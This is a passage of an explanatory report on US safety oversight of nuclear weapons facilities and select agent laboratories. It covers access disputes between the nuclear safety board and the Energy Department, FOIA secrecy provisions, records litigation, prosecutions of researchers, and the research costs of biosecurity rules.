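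Some contractors were no longer sure whether they could talk to the board's staff without an official present. The department still provided information, and it told GAO that it had supplied more than 4,000 documents in the order's first two years, but some requests took months.

The clearest setback for safety was a delay in planning safety improvements at Pantex, a plant that handles nuclear explosives, after the board's 2019 recommendation. Under the old manual, the department's staff would have consulted the board's staff while planning the improvements. This time they did not, and the board found the plan inadequate. The department had to write another, which satisfied the board in September 2020, 19 months after the recommendation. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that it would have helped to involve the board's staff earlier. GAO's evidence is of delay and confusion rather than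 accidents.

### Congress overrules the department

The defence authorization act that became law on 20 December 2019 replaced the board's "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access". Congress confirmed that the board's mission covers workers and that a facility's hazard rating cannot limit the board's access. It also confirmed that the board can see deliberative material, but the board may not publish any that the law otherwise protects. The board and the department must report to Congress every six months on any written request for access that the secretary has refused. The department replaced Order 140.1 with Order 140.1A on 15 June 2020.

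That October, GAO concluded that several parts of the original order had been inconsistent with the law even before Congress amended it. The secretary could still refuse access to a person who did not need it for their duties, and GAO found disagreement about how far this power went. The board believed the secretary could turn away a particular employee but not the board as a whole, while some of the department's lawyers suggested that broader refusals were allowed. GAO recommended a written agreement on this point and on routine dealings, and the board and the department signed one in February 2022.

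### One member and fewer documents, 2025 and 2026

The same 2019 act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) points out. The board then depended on prompt nominations, which it did not get. It needs three members for a quorum, which it lost when Connery retired in January 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended in October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that his departure left Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member.

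Before he left, Summers gave senior staff some of the board's powers, including the power to require reports from the secretary. But the Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the agency would lose its ability to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. It reached the one-year mark in January 2026. The secretary must answer recommendations publicly, but that duty has little effect if nobody can issue new ones.

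The board lost members before its access worsened in October 2025. Summers (2025) told Congress that the department had refused none of the board's written requests in the first half of that year, when the board already lacked a quorum. Some officials blamed the missing quorum for the department's later failure to respond, but the board replied that the department's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum.

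In early 2026 NNSA withdrew access that the board's staff had held for years. It removed them from a regular call in which the weapons sites discuss safety problems, although it still sent them the slides. It also cut off their access to safety reports and databases at the Nevada test site. When the reports resumed, NNSA had deleted whatever it considered unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. The board's staff can't check whether a deleted passage was relevant, although such redactions may be harmless in a report about, for example, an office block.

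On 10 March two senior officials sent the managers of the department's sites a memorandum telling them to withhold draft standards and deliberative information, and to refer any request that might exceed the board's authority to headquarters. The board's letter of 29 April to the energy secretary reproduces the memorandum in full (DNFSB, 2026). The officials relied mostly on jurisdiction and executive privilege. They argued that the board was only an adviser, that it had no say over non-nuclear buildings, and that the law excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions. They mentioned the department's security obligations once, in passing, and did not cite any leak.

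The board objected that Congress had already settled the argument over deliberative material. It also pointed out that the officials had cited the law's exclusion for weapons safety but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. The distinction matters at Pantex, where the board reviews the safety of the people taking a bomb apart but not the bomb's design.

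In July the board's report to Congress listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called the access problems the most significant in the board's history (DNFSB, 2026). The day after the memorandum's date, NNSA had paused its support for the board's review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, saying that it needed to check whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon, and workers also use the testers to confirm that some of the weapons' safety components work. The board could not carry out the review. That removed an independent check on the testers, though it doesn't show that they are unsafe.

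The board has kept some access to the department's sites and documents. Greg Sosson, one of the two officials who signed the March memorandum, wrote in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (April 2026) that the board still had inspectors at five sites and that the department typically gave it more than 3,000 documents a year.

The restrictions came while the department was rewriting its safety rules, and the board had not seen many of the drafts. In August 2026 the department announced that it had revised 46 directives and cancelled four under an initiative called Project Velocity. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 20 November, the signatories asked the department's inspector general to investigate. They feared, among other things, that the changes would eliminate standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. The dispute over the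 board was also unresolved that month. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, described the continuing limits in Nevada, and the Arms Control Association (2026), in *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, complained that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

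## The select agent rules and their secrecy provisions, 1996 to 2004

The Army imposed secrecy on nuclear work almost from the start, and Congress added an outside safety board 46 years later. In work with pathogens, safety guidance came before security rules. American microbiologists outside the military had long published freely and mailed each other cultures, and federal guidance dealt mainly with how to avoid infection. Security rules followed in three steps between 1996 and 2002. In the last, Congress also barred federal agencies from releasing many of the records outsiders would need to judge how safely the laboratories worked.

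### From transfers to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a culture collection in Maryland. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over false details in his order, because owning the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list the organisms and toxins most useful to terrorists and to regulate their transfer.

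Gottron and Shea note in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009), a report for Congress, that the 1996 law did not regulate possession of select agents. A laboratory that had stored anthrax since the 1970s and never sent any out did not have to report it. When the anthrax letters arrived in the autumn of 2001, the government had no complete list of the places that held the bacterium.

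Past cases gave good reason to control the supply of biological agents. According to data compiled by a researcher named Carus and cited in *Pathogen Security*, criminals and terrorists had bought agents from legitimate suppliers or stolen them in more than half of the known instances. In the others, they had produced the agent themselves or used naturally contaminated material, which no laboratory rule could prevent.

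The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. It also barred a new class of "restricted persons" from possessing or shipping select agents. The class includes fugitives, unlawful drug users, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people once committed to a mental institution, and anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Some early proposals would have denied all foreigners access to the most dangerous pathogens. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, supporters of these proposals gave up once they saw that a ban would isolate American scientists and slow research on infectious disease. Congress instead excluded illegal immigrants and, unless they were permanent residents,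 citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (the Bioterrorism Act) became law on 12 June 2002 and extended the controls to possession. Holders of listed agents had 90 days to declare them. About 200 institutions destroyed their stocks or gave them away rather than register, according to Gottron and Shea. By February 2009 the programme had 386 registered institutions and about 15,300 people with permission to handle select agents. State and local governments ran 127 of the institutions, many of them public health laboratories, and 117 were academic.

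### What a laboratory has to do

A university that wants to study plague bacteria must first register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Department of Agriculture registers laboratories that work on animal and plant diseases. The university must show a lawful purpose and describe its strains and where they came from, in enough detail to help investigators trace a sample later. The government keeps these details in a national database with the laboratory's name and location. The university also submits plans for security and biosafety. As of 2009, CDC made announced inspections of each laboratory at least once every three years.

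The university then names the people who need access, each of whom must pass a security risk assessment. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the current steps. A staff member known as the responsible official requests access on the applicant's behalf and obtains an identifying number from the Justice Department. The applicant fills in form FD-961 and gives two sets of fingerprints. The responsible official sends these to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, which checks the applicant against government databases.

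*Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the section of the U.S. Code that now contains the health part of the 2002 Act, allows that search for only two purposes. The first is to find out whether the applicant is a restricted person, in which case the university must deny access. The second is to find out whether a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being an agent of a foreign power, in which case the health secretary decides whether to allow access. Applicants can ask for a review of a refusal, but the secretary may rely on evidence withheld from them if revealing it could compromise national security or an investigation. The government must repeat the check at least every five years. Some institutions ask more often. UT Health San Antonio, for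 instance, requires its staff to complete a statement for the campus police each calendar year saying whether they have become restricted persons.

A database search can find only recorded information. Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, kept his access for several years after these rules took effect.

Once staff have clearance, the university must limit access to those with a "legitimate need" to handle the agents, and keep an inventory and records of who enters. It must promptly report a theft or loss to the government and the police. It must also report any release outside the containment area, and later federal regulations required it to report worker exposures too. Fines for violations can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution. The Act does not require reports of near misses, so there may be no record of them outside the institution.

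### The nondisclosure clause

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The third of its nine exemptions covers records that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The 2002 Act requires agencies to withhold five kinds of record, under section 262a(h) of title 42.

| Record | What federal agencies must withhold | Must disclosure be dangerous? |
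|---|---|---|
| Registration and transfer papers | All of them, plus information drawn from them that identifies a particular laboratory, its location or its agents | No |
| The national database and other compilations | The whole database, and the site-specific details in other compilations | No |
| Records describing protection against unauthorised access | The portions that reveal the measures at a particular site or for a particular shipment | No |
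| Notifications of a release, theft or loss | The whole notification | No |
| Inspection reports | The portions that identify a particular laboratory's agents, or its name or location | Yes, in the agency's judgement |

Congress restricted the release of accident reports more tightly than the release of security plans. An official who receives a request for a document about locks and alarms has to remove only the passages that describe them. If the request is for a notification that bacteria escaped, the official must withhold all of it, even if it describes a torn suit and would be of no use to a thief. The official does not have to consider whether disclosure would do any harm. Inspection reports are easier to obtain, because the law protects only their identifying details, and only after the agency has found that disclosing them would be dangerous.

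The National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page reproduces a clause for agricultural agents that is nearly identical to the health clause, except that its test for inspection reports is danger to animals, plants or their products. Congress backdated the health clause to April 1996, so that it also covered papers from the earlier transfer programme.

The clause gives no authority to withhold information from Congress or its committees, or from anyone with a right to it under another federal law or a treaty. Agencies keep their ordinary FOIA duties for general security policies and for statistics on registrations and inspections. The clause also restricts only disclosures under FOIA, so it does not stop CDC from sending every laboratory an anonymous account of an accident and how to avoid another. Yet in 2009 Gottron and Shea still listed a mechanism for sharing lessons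 learned as something that laboratories and others could build.

Under a separate part of the Act, when a laboratory reports a release and the health secretary finds that it threatens public health or safety, the secretary must act to notify state and local health authorities and, "if necessary", the public. People living nearby therefore depend on the laboratory to report the release and on the secretary to judge it serious. The secretary must also send Congress a yearly report on the number and nature of thefts, losses and releases. In 2022 Congress added a requirement that two of its committees be told of any such event at a federal laboratory within 72 hours of the secretary learning of it.

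The clause binds only federal agencies. It names the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation, and also covers other federal agencies that receive the information from them, hold select agents themselves, or fund a registered laboratory and get the information from it. A state university counts as a "person" that must register, but it is not a federal agency, and FOIA does not govern its files. The clause therefore gives universities and state health departments no ground for refusing a request, though state law may give them one.

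### Requests for records

Universities in Texas tried several other grounds for withholding records. Public bodies in the state must usually ask its attorney general for a ruling before they withhold records, so the arguments are on file. In 2003 an assistant news director at a Lubbock television station asked Texas Tech's medical campus for papers on safety and security concerns in its select agent laboratories. The Texas Attorney General's ruling, *OR2003-3344* (2003), came in May, four months after a Texas Tech professor had reported vials of plague bacteria missing. It allowed the university to withhold papers prepared for its biohazards committee, under a state law that protects the records of "medical committees". The university had to release most of the papers that staff had written for other reasons.

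Five months later Edward Hammond was less successful. He ran the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons, and had asked the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston for its biosafety committee's approvals, denials and orders to stop work since September 2001. The university first defended the committee's secrecy under a federal rule for research on human subjects, then admitted that the rule did not apply. In *OR2003-7047* (2003), the Texas Attorney General still let it withhold everything, because the definition of a medical committee was broad enough to include the biosafety committee.

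Texas courts had read the law on medical committees, which did not concern terrorism, as protecting "open and thorough review" in hospitals. Doctors may speak more freely about mistakes if nobody outside will read the minutes. This is a fair argument for keeping the discussion of an accident confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding the resulting decision, such as an order to stop an experiment.

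Claims based on security were less successful when a university had to explain them. In 2005 Texas Tech refused to release papers on an Army project about mixtures of toxins, citing federal law, state homeland security law and a promise of confidentiality it had made to get the money. The Texas attorney general ruled in *OR2005-04168* (2005) that FOIA and its exemptions do not apply to state bodies and that a university cannot sign away the public's rights by contract. The ruling also found that mentioning toxins was not enough to keep the papers secret, because the university had not shown how a particular document would help somebody build a weapon. The university could still withhold some details of the research that it said had commercial value.

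Hammond also asked hundreds of institutions for the minutes of their biosafety committees. These committees were first set up as a check on genetic engineering. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has guidelines that require them to give their minutes to anyone who asks. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), submitted to Congress, describes the replies. Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York said its minutes were available only on a "need to know basis". After a long correspondence, it admitted that it had no minutes because the committee did not meet. Until then, outsiders could not discover this failure of safety oversight, because the hospital claimed that the minutes were secret.

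Hammond selected 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above and compared their committee minutes with public lists of federal grants. He could confirm at only two of them that the committee had reviewed every relevant grant. But at 32 institutions he found no grant that needed such a laboratory, and a committee may have reviewed a project without recording it well. An earlier article, reposted by GMWatch as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), reports that the committees and NIH replied that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines. Hammond also told Congress that CDC refused every FOIA request for information on laboratory accidents. If the requests were for notifications of releases, the Act required CDC to refuse them.

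A dispute in Hawaii later tested the part of the clause that covers inspections. In 2014 CDC inspectors found more than two dozen violations at a University of Hawaii laboratory. Some concerned security, such as an alarm system that the university had installed but not switched on, and others concerned safety, such as staff who did not understand their breathing equipment. When USA Today asked for the records, university officials refused, citing the 2002 Act among their reasons. *Inside Univ of Hawaii's secretive biolab* (2015), the newspaper's article as reposted by Hawai'i Free Press, pointed out that the secrecy provisions did not apply to them.

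CDC was bound by the clause but read it very broadly. It refused to release any of the inspection report to the Civil Beat Law Center, a Honolulu open-government group, which sued in January 2016. Civil Beat's *CDC Secrecy Over UH Biolab Safety Failures Challenged in Court* (2016) reports the centre's argument that Congress had allowed CDC to black out sensitive passages but not to withhold the whole document, and that some of the information was already in public federal databases. CDC later released heavily redacted copies, then a letter setting out the violations while the case was on appeal.

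In July 2019 a federal appeals court confirmed that the 2002 Act is a valid reason to withhold records under FOIA, according to Justia's *Civil Beat Law Center v. Centers for Disease Control & Prevention* (2019). But it overturned a lower court's decision that CDC could remove every reference to the university's laboratory, as Blutstein explains in *Court opinion issued July 10, 2019*. The agency had to decide case by case whether disclosure would be dangerous, as Civil Beat reported in *Court Rejects Feds Withholding of Info in UH Biolab Inspection Report* (2019). The ruling came 17 years after the Act and five years after the inspection. It does little for someone who wants a notification of a release, because Congress did not require any finding of danger for withholding those notifications.

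### What thieves and neighbours could learn

The case for keeping the national database secret is strong. Anyone could learn from a scientific paper that a particular university worked on plague, but the database would let a thief compare several hundred sites and choose a small laboratory with the right strain and few guards. Even Hammond, who campaigned for openness, agreed that American laboratories were the easiest place for a would-be bioterrorist to get materials and knowledge.

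Records from a single site can also help a thief. In 2007 a medical school in Dallas asked to withhold papers about its work on ricin, a poison made from castor beans. It argued that its alarm logs would reveal patterns in police responses and false alarms, and that its inventories would show who had access to the ricin and how much there was. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2007-16407* (2007) accepted the security arguments for passages that revealed weak points or the toxin's location, and rejected them for the rest.

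People living near high-containment laboratories had reasons to ask about them in these years. Gottron and Shea cite an estimate that annual federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008. Much of the money went to universities and companies. Hammond calculated that the laboratories then planned or under construction would increase the country's floor space for the most dangerous pathogens about twelvefold. Some were being built in cities, and others were planned at nuclear weapons laboratories, where secrecy could lead foreign governments to suspect that the United States was making biological weapons.

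Doctors and health officials needed the information more urgently than most residents did. Laboratories had to plan for emergencies with the fire brigade and other first responders, but these plans did not always include the health officials who would have to order a quarantine or organise vaccinations if an infection spread. There was no national count of how often laboratory workers fell ill from their work. Many such infections seem to occur without any accident that the worker notices, and the duty to report a release does not help when nobody knows that one has happened. The first sign may be a fever that sends the worker to a doctor, and a doctor who does not know which pathogens the patient handles may take days to test for the right one.

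Even state health departments could not count on getting the list of places that held select agents. Some years after the Act, the federal programme was willing to tell Arkansas's health department which places in the state were on it, so that the department could prepare for a release. But the programme first wanted an assurance that the state's open-records law would not force the department to pass the information on. The condition was reasonable, and it let health officials learn the risks without making the locations public. But they could be left without the information while lawyers worked out whether the state could keep it secret.

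Hammond thought the conflict was smaller than the laboratories claimed. After more than 1,000 requests for records, he told Congress that removing room numbers and details of security systems was enough to meet the security concerns, and that many of the records contained neither. His argument is persuasive for accident reports and committee minutes, but less so for a list of which agents each laboratory holds, because a doctor and a thief would both want to know the pathogen's name and the laboratory's address.

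Texas later decided that question in the public's favour. In 2009 the Texas Legislature considered *An Act relating to confidentiality of information regarding certain agents*, which as introduced would have exempted all information about select agents from the state's open-records law. The version that became law, the Texas Government Code's *Confidentiality of Information Regarding Select Agents*, is much narrower. It lets a public laboratory withhold the exact place where it keeps an agent and the names of most people authorised to handle it, but the laboratory may not use the exemption to hide which select agents it has. A resident of Galveston can therefore ask the university which select agents it keeps, although CDC is not allowed to release the university's registration in answer to the same question.

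## Who could still do select agent research, 2003 to 2018

On 14 January 2003 Thomas Butler, who ran the infectious diseases division at Texas Tech's medical school in Lubbock, told the police that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents rushed to the city. The alarm ended when Butler wrote a statement saying he had already destroyed the vials, according to CIDRAP's *Report of missing plague specimens in Texas was false alarm* (2003). Agents arrested him the next evening for giving false information to a federal officer. He later said he had signed the confession under duress, according to Miller's *Thomas Butler convicted*.

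Prosecutors first charged Butler with 15 counts of smuggling and lying, which carried up to 74 years in prison. In September they added 54 more, as Brickley reported in *Plague researcher charged with new crimes*. One of Butler's lawyers said the new counts mainly concerned a dispute with the university over money two drug companies had paid him for unrelated research.

On 1 December a jury convicted Butler on 47 of the 69 counts but acquitted him of smuggling plague samples and of lying to the FBI. Only three of the convictions involved plague, all for samples he had sent to a researcher in Tanzania, according to the news site OODA Loop. The judge sentenced him to two years out of a possible nine, as Malakoff (2004) explained in *Butler Gambles on Appeal*. The appeal failed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006, according to FAS's *In Support of Thomas C. Butler*.

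The prosecution did have a serious point about safety. An FBI agent testified that Butler had carried samples on commercial flights in a foot locker checked with his luggage. According to The Washington Times (2003), the agent asked what might happen if a baggage handler came into contact with the samples, and Butler replied that it could lead to "serious illness or death". He also told the agent that he had never heard of any hazardous-materials laws, but prosecutors produced evidence that the government and drug companies had advised him on handling such material.

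Many of Butler's colleagues thought the case would do more harm than good. Alberts and Fineberg (2003), the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, wrote to the attorney general that the case might discourage other scientists from research on bioterrorism. Four Nobel laureates complained that the government had responded to Butler's voluntary report of missing material by ruining his career (Agre, Altman and colleagues, 2003, *Statement by Nobel Laureates*). Scientists were less united after the verdict. A few thought the convictions proved Butler partly guilty, and nearly all who spoke to Miller for *Butler verdict perplexes* said they knew too little about the case to tell what he had done.

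Butler's report about the vials brought in the investigators, and he eventually lost his job, his medical licence and his liberty, although the jury did not punish him for reporting. A scientist with a badly kept freezer and some careless paperwork could reasonably conclude that it was safer to say nothing. In a later survey of select agent researchers, cited in *Pathogen Security*, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. Laboratories still sent the government 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, so the case did not stop people from reporting, but nobody knows how many reports it deterred.

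Students also risked prosecution. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that he was left with a record that could end his hopes of a military career.

### Lost collections and foreign colleagues

Officials drafting the detailed rules in late 2002 counted 1,653 laboratories that held listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. By 2009, 386 institutions were registered. The difference between these figures doesn't show how many gave up, because one university can have many laboratories. The roughly 200 institutions that got rid of their stocks to avoid registering are better evidence of a loss.

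It is harder to say what science lost with those stocks, because, as Stephen Morse, the CDC scientist who wrote *Pathogen Security*, rightly says, nobody kept a count. Morse, who is not a neutral judge because he helped to design the original 1996 controls, says that the select agent programme worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections. He also points out that some collections had already disappeared for lack of money before the rules existed. Destruction continued in later years. Laboratories told a federal committee in 2015 that they had destroyed potentially valuable samples because they could not meet the standards for verifying inventories, or because a transfer had taken longer than the rules allowed.

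The effect on research could be severe even when the security benefit was small. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how CDC's clearance rules halted John Galgiani's work at the University of Arizona on an epidemic of Valley fever, a lung disease. The fungus that causes it lives in the desert soil, where a terrorist could collect it without going near a laboratory. A sample of the fungus was also the only select agent that a US laboratory definitely lost between 2004 and 2010, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it during processing. By 2015 the fungus was no longer a select agent.

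The law barred citizens of only a few countries, but the FBI's security risk assessment made it harder for many other foreigners to work with select agents. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) found that an assessment took one to a few months for an American and could take much longer for a foreigner, whose records were hard to get. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited. One large veterinary laboratory chose not to register, partly because it often employed the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

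Collaboration with foreign laboratories slowed. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, wanted a sample of the Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. A German institute had studied the case, but Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that Hensley still did not have the sample after nine months of trying. Other countries had adopted their own strict rules, which she said made their scientists hesitate to share viruses.

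### Anthrax and Ebola papers before and after the laws

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure these effects. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, leaving out papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles. They counted the papers and their authors, noted which authors were new to the field, and used joint authorship to trace which institutions worked together. As a control they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover and that commonly causes hospital infections. They also interviewed researchers by telephone.

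Several of the expected harms did not appear. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), American scientists did not leave in large numbers, and research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. The number of papers rose markedly, more institutions joined the field, and the Army collaborated more than before.

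However, the number of papers per dollar fell sharply. The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

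Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the security rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure roughly corrects for whatever was raising costs throughout microbiology, and leaves an increase of nearly 4 times for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and about 1.5 times for Ebola (2.3 ÷ 1.5).

Even the corrected figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the anthrax letters led to a large increase in funding as well as new laws. Suppose a field that had $1 million and produced 17 papers now gets $10 million and produces 30. Its output has nearly doubled, but its papers per million dollars have fallen from 17 to three. Some of the extra money may have paid for guards and paperwork. Some may have paid for experiments on monkeys, which cost far more than work in a dish, or for projects meant to produce a vaccine instead of a paper. Papers also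 appear years after the grant that paid for them, so a rapid rise in funding lowers the ratio for a while even if nobody works less efficiently. The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot correct for any of this, because no comparable emergency increased its funding.

The interviews suggest that the rules accounted for some of the cost. Casman told Grant that everyone she spoke to complained about the paperwork, and that some said their work took twice as long. Researchers had to record the precise volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

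The findings on people are more relevant to safety. Many new scientists entered the field after 2002, even allowing for the extra funding, but many soon left. The researchers found no such turnover among scientists who studied *Klebsiella*. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees. A count of authors also misses technicians and safety officers, who seldom appear as authors, and anyone who was deterred before publishing.

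Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and declined for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, where the access rules should have mattered least. It may have come from general caution about anything labeled "anthrax", or from something unrelated to the rules.

### Bruce Ivins and the screening of insiders

Ivins, whom the FBI named as the sender of the anthrax letters, had worked for about 30 years at the Army's infectious disease institute, partly on vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

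Officials could not rely on a database search to stop such an insider, so they looked to personnel reliability programmes, which the armed forces already used for people who handle nuclear weapons. These programmes check people's health and character before granting access and monitor them afterwards for signs of trouble. The Army introduced one for its biological laboratories. Hensley told Grant that in 1998 it took about a month to get into the most secure laboratories at her institute. By 2010, with psychological and medical tests added to the background checks, new staff needed six to nine months just to enter the level below, where they trained.

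The best argument for stricter screening is that an inventory can miss a theft of bacteria. Because bacteria multiply, a thief can take an invisible trace from a vial, put the vial back and grow a large culture within a day or so. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that counting vials therefore gives a false sense of security. It recommended keeping records of who has access and when, but those records cannot show what a person with access intends. A laboratory therefore has to depend heavily on the honesty of its staff. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a recent review, still cites the anthrax letters as a reason for rigorous background checks.

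Psychological screening is difficult because would-be attackers are extremely rare. Suppose one of the about 15,300 people with access to select agents in early 2009 was planning an attack, and a test could identify nine in ten attackers while wrongly flagging only 2% of everybody else. The test would probably catch the attacker, but it would also flag about 306 harmless people. The laboratories would then have to investigate all of them or remove them from their work. No psychological test is likely to be nearly that accurate.

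In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, found too little evidence that reliability programmes work to justify their burden and advised against a formal national one. It preferred better hiring practices and a stronger sense of responsibility among staff. The National Academies committee similarly wanted people in laboratories to "watch out for each other", in the words of a ScienceBlog summary. According to the same summary, some security measures can also improve safety if researchers help to design them.

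This approach works only if colleagues notice a problem and are willing to mention it. But it has an advantage for safety, because a colleague who is drunk, exhausted or distracted is far more likely to cause an accident than to carry out an attack. A formal programme could reduce safety if staff hide an illness or avoid a doctor for fear of losing their access.

Both bodies also wanted the government to stop treating every agent alike. The National Academies committee argued that a single list of more than 80 agents drew attention away from the most dangerous ones. It recommended grading the agents by risk and creating a quick way to remove those that no longer belonged on the list.

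President Obama ordered a graded list in July 2010, and new rules in 2012 created a top category called Tier 1, which included anthrax, plague and Ebola. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents had to assess each person's suitability both before granting access and on a continuing basis afterwards. They also had to give staff a way to report concerns about themselves and each other. The government adopted the grading its advisers wanted, along with much of the screening they had doubted. It has been slow to take agents off the list. *Trimming tiers*, published in 2025, found that Tier 1 had changed only twice, both times because the government added an agent.

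### What the rules cost laboratories after 2012

The federal government asked laboratories about the burdens of the select agent rules in 2015, after a series of accidents in its own facilities. The National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015) collected comments from 118 people, some of whom described a "love-hate" relationship with the rules. Many said students and established researchers were leaving for work on unlisted organisms, but they supplied no data. Others thought the field was shrinking to a normal size after 15 years of overexpansion.

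Berger and colleagues gathered more specific examples three years later for the US Air Force Academy. Suitability checks for Tier 1 staff could cost more than $2,000 a person. One researcher estimated that he spent 20 to 25% of his time on administration. A graduate degree that involved select agents took one or two years longer than average. The study was based on a limited number of interviews, so it could not show how common these problems were, and it did not try to estimate the overall cost.

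It did find that several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but had continued to hire people to study tuberculosis, which also requires a high-containment laboratory. This suggests that the select agent rules, more than the general difficulty of high-containment work, were keeping people out. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 to 276 during 2016. Sixteen withdrew that year, although some did so because their research interests had changed or the work had moved elsewhere.

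Some of the money that laboratories spent on compliance went to safety. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratories had sent out live anthrax samples that they believed were dead. To prevent more accidents of this kind, the government began requiring laboratories in 2017 to prove that their methods of killing select agents worked. The tests could cost from $100,000 to several million dollars, and nearly a year later several virus laboratories still had no approved method.

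### Which burdens affected safety

Most of the documented losses were in productivity. A laboratory that publishes half as many papers for the same money is wasteful but not necessarily dangerous, and a student who takes six years to finish a degree instead of five may even be better trained.

Some losses reduced the country's protection against disease without making laboratories more dangerous. Many scientists who studied the SARS coronavirus shut down their programmes when the government listed it as a select agent in 2012, seven years before a related virus caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Several makers of animal vaccines and diagnostic tests stopped producing them because of rising compliance costs and small profits. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing for select agents, partly because they feared penalties for paperwork mistakes. An outbreak could therefore spread further before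 anyone identified it.

The loss of practical training was the clearest risk to safety inside laboratories. Berger and colleagues found that several research institutions had ended or greatly reduced their programmes for visiting scientists, because most hosts ran their own clearance process even for visitors who already had clearance at home. In these programmes, visitors had learned from experienced people how to handle dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that limited the number of cleared staff also had less capacity to train students. New employees could not work with select agents unescorted until they were cleared, although many laboratories used the delay to teach them the procedures in a lower-risk room.

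Public health laboratories often test many kinds of sample in one shared space, so they could not limit clearance to a few specialists as a university might. Several gave up their Tier 1 work or their registration. Others had so few cleared staff that an absence could delay tests on patients. At one of the 2015 meetings, participants said that the cost of the rules left public health laboratories without enough money to deal with infections among their own workers. They gave no figures, but if they were right, the rules directly reduced safety.

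Nobody has shown that lost training or high turnover caused a particular accident. The 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 included 639 releases, but there was no comparable count from before the rules, so the figure cannot show whether laboratories became safer. None of the reports described a theft, which is encouraging but weak evidence of security, because a careful thief could have taken material without removing a vial.

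The rules also improved safety, as their critics acknowledged. People told the National Science and Technology Council that no other regulation required inspections of laboratory safety, and that inspections made staff more careful. The Tier 1 rules required a health programme for everyone with access, which could help a doctor recognise an infection early. Inspections helped less when inspectors gave a typing error in a report the same weight as a serious lapse in safety or security, because staff then had to spend time on both.

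Some of the harm to training was avoidable. The council recommended that scientists with clearance at one registered institution should be able to start at another without waiting for a new FBI assessment, unless there was a specific reason for concern. The government would still know where they worked and could withdraw their access. Host institutions would still need to check the suitability of anyone handling Tier 1 agents, but an experienced scientist could begin other work, and teach others to do it safely, without waiting several more months.

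## Laboratory incidents reported late or kept from view, 2004 to 2026

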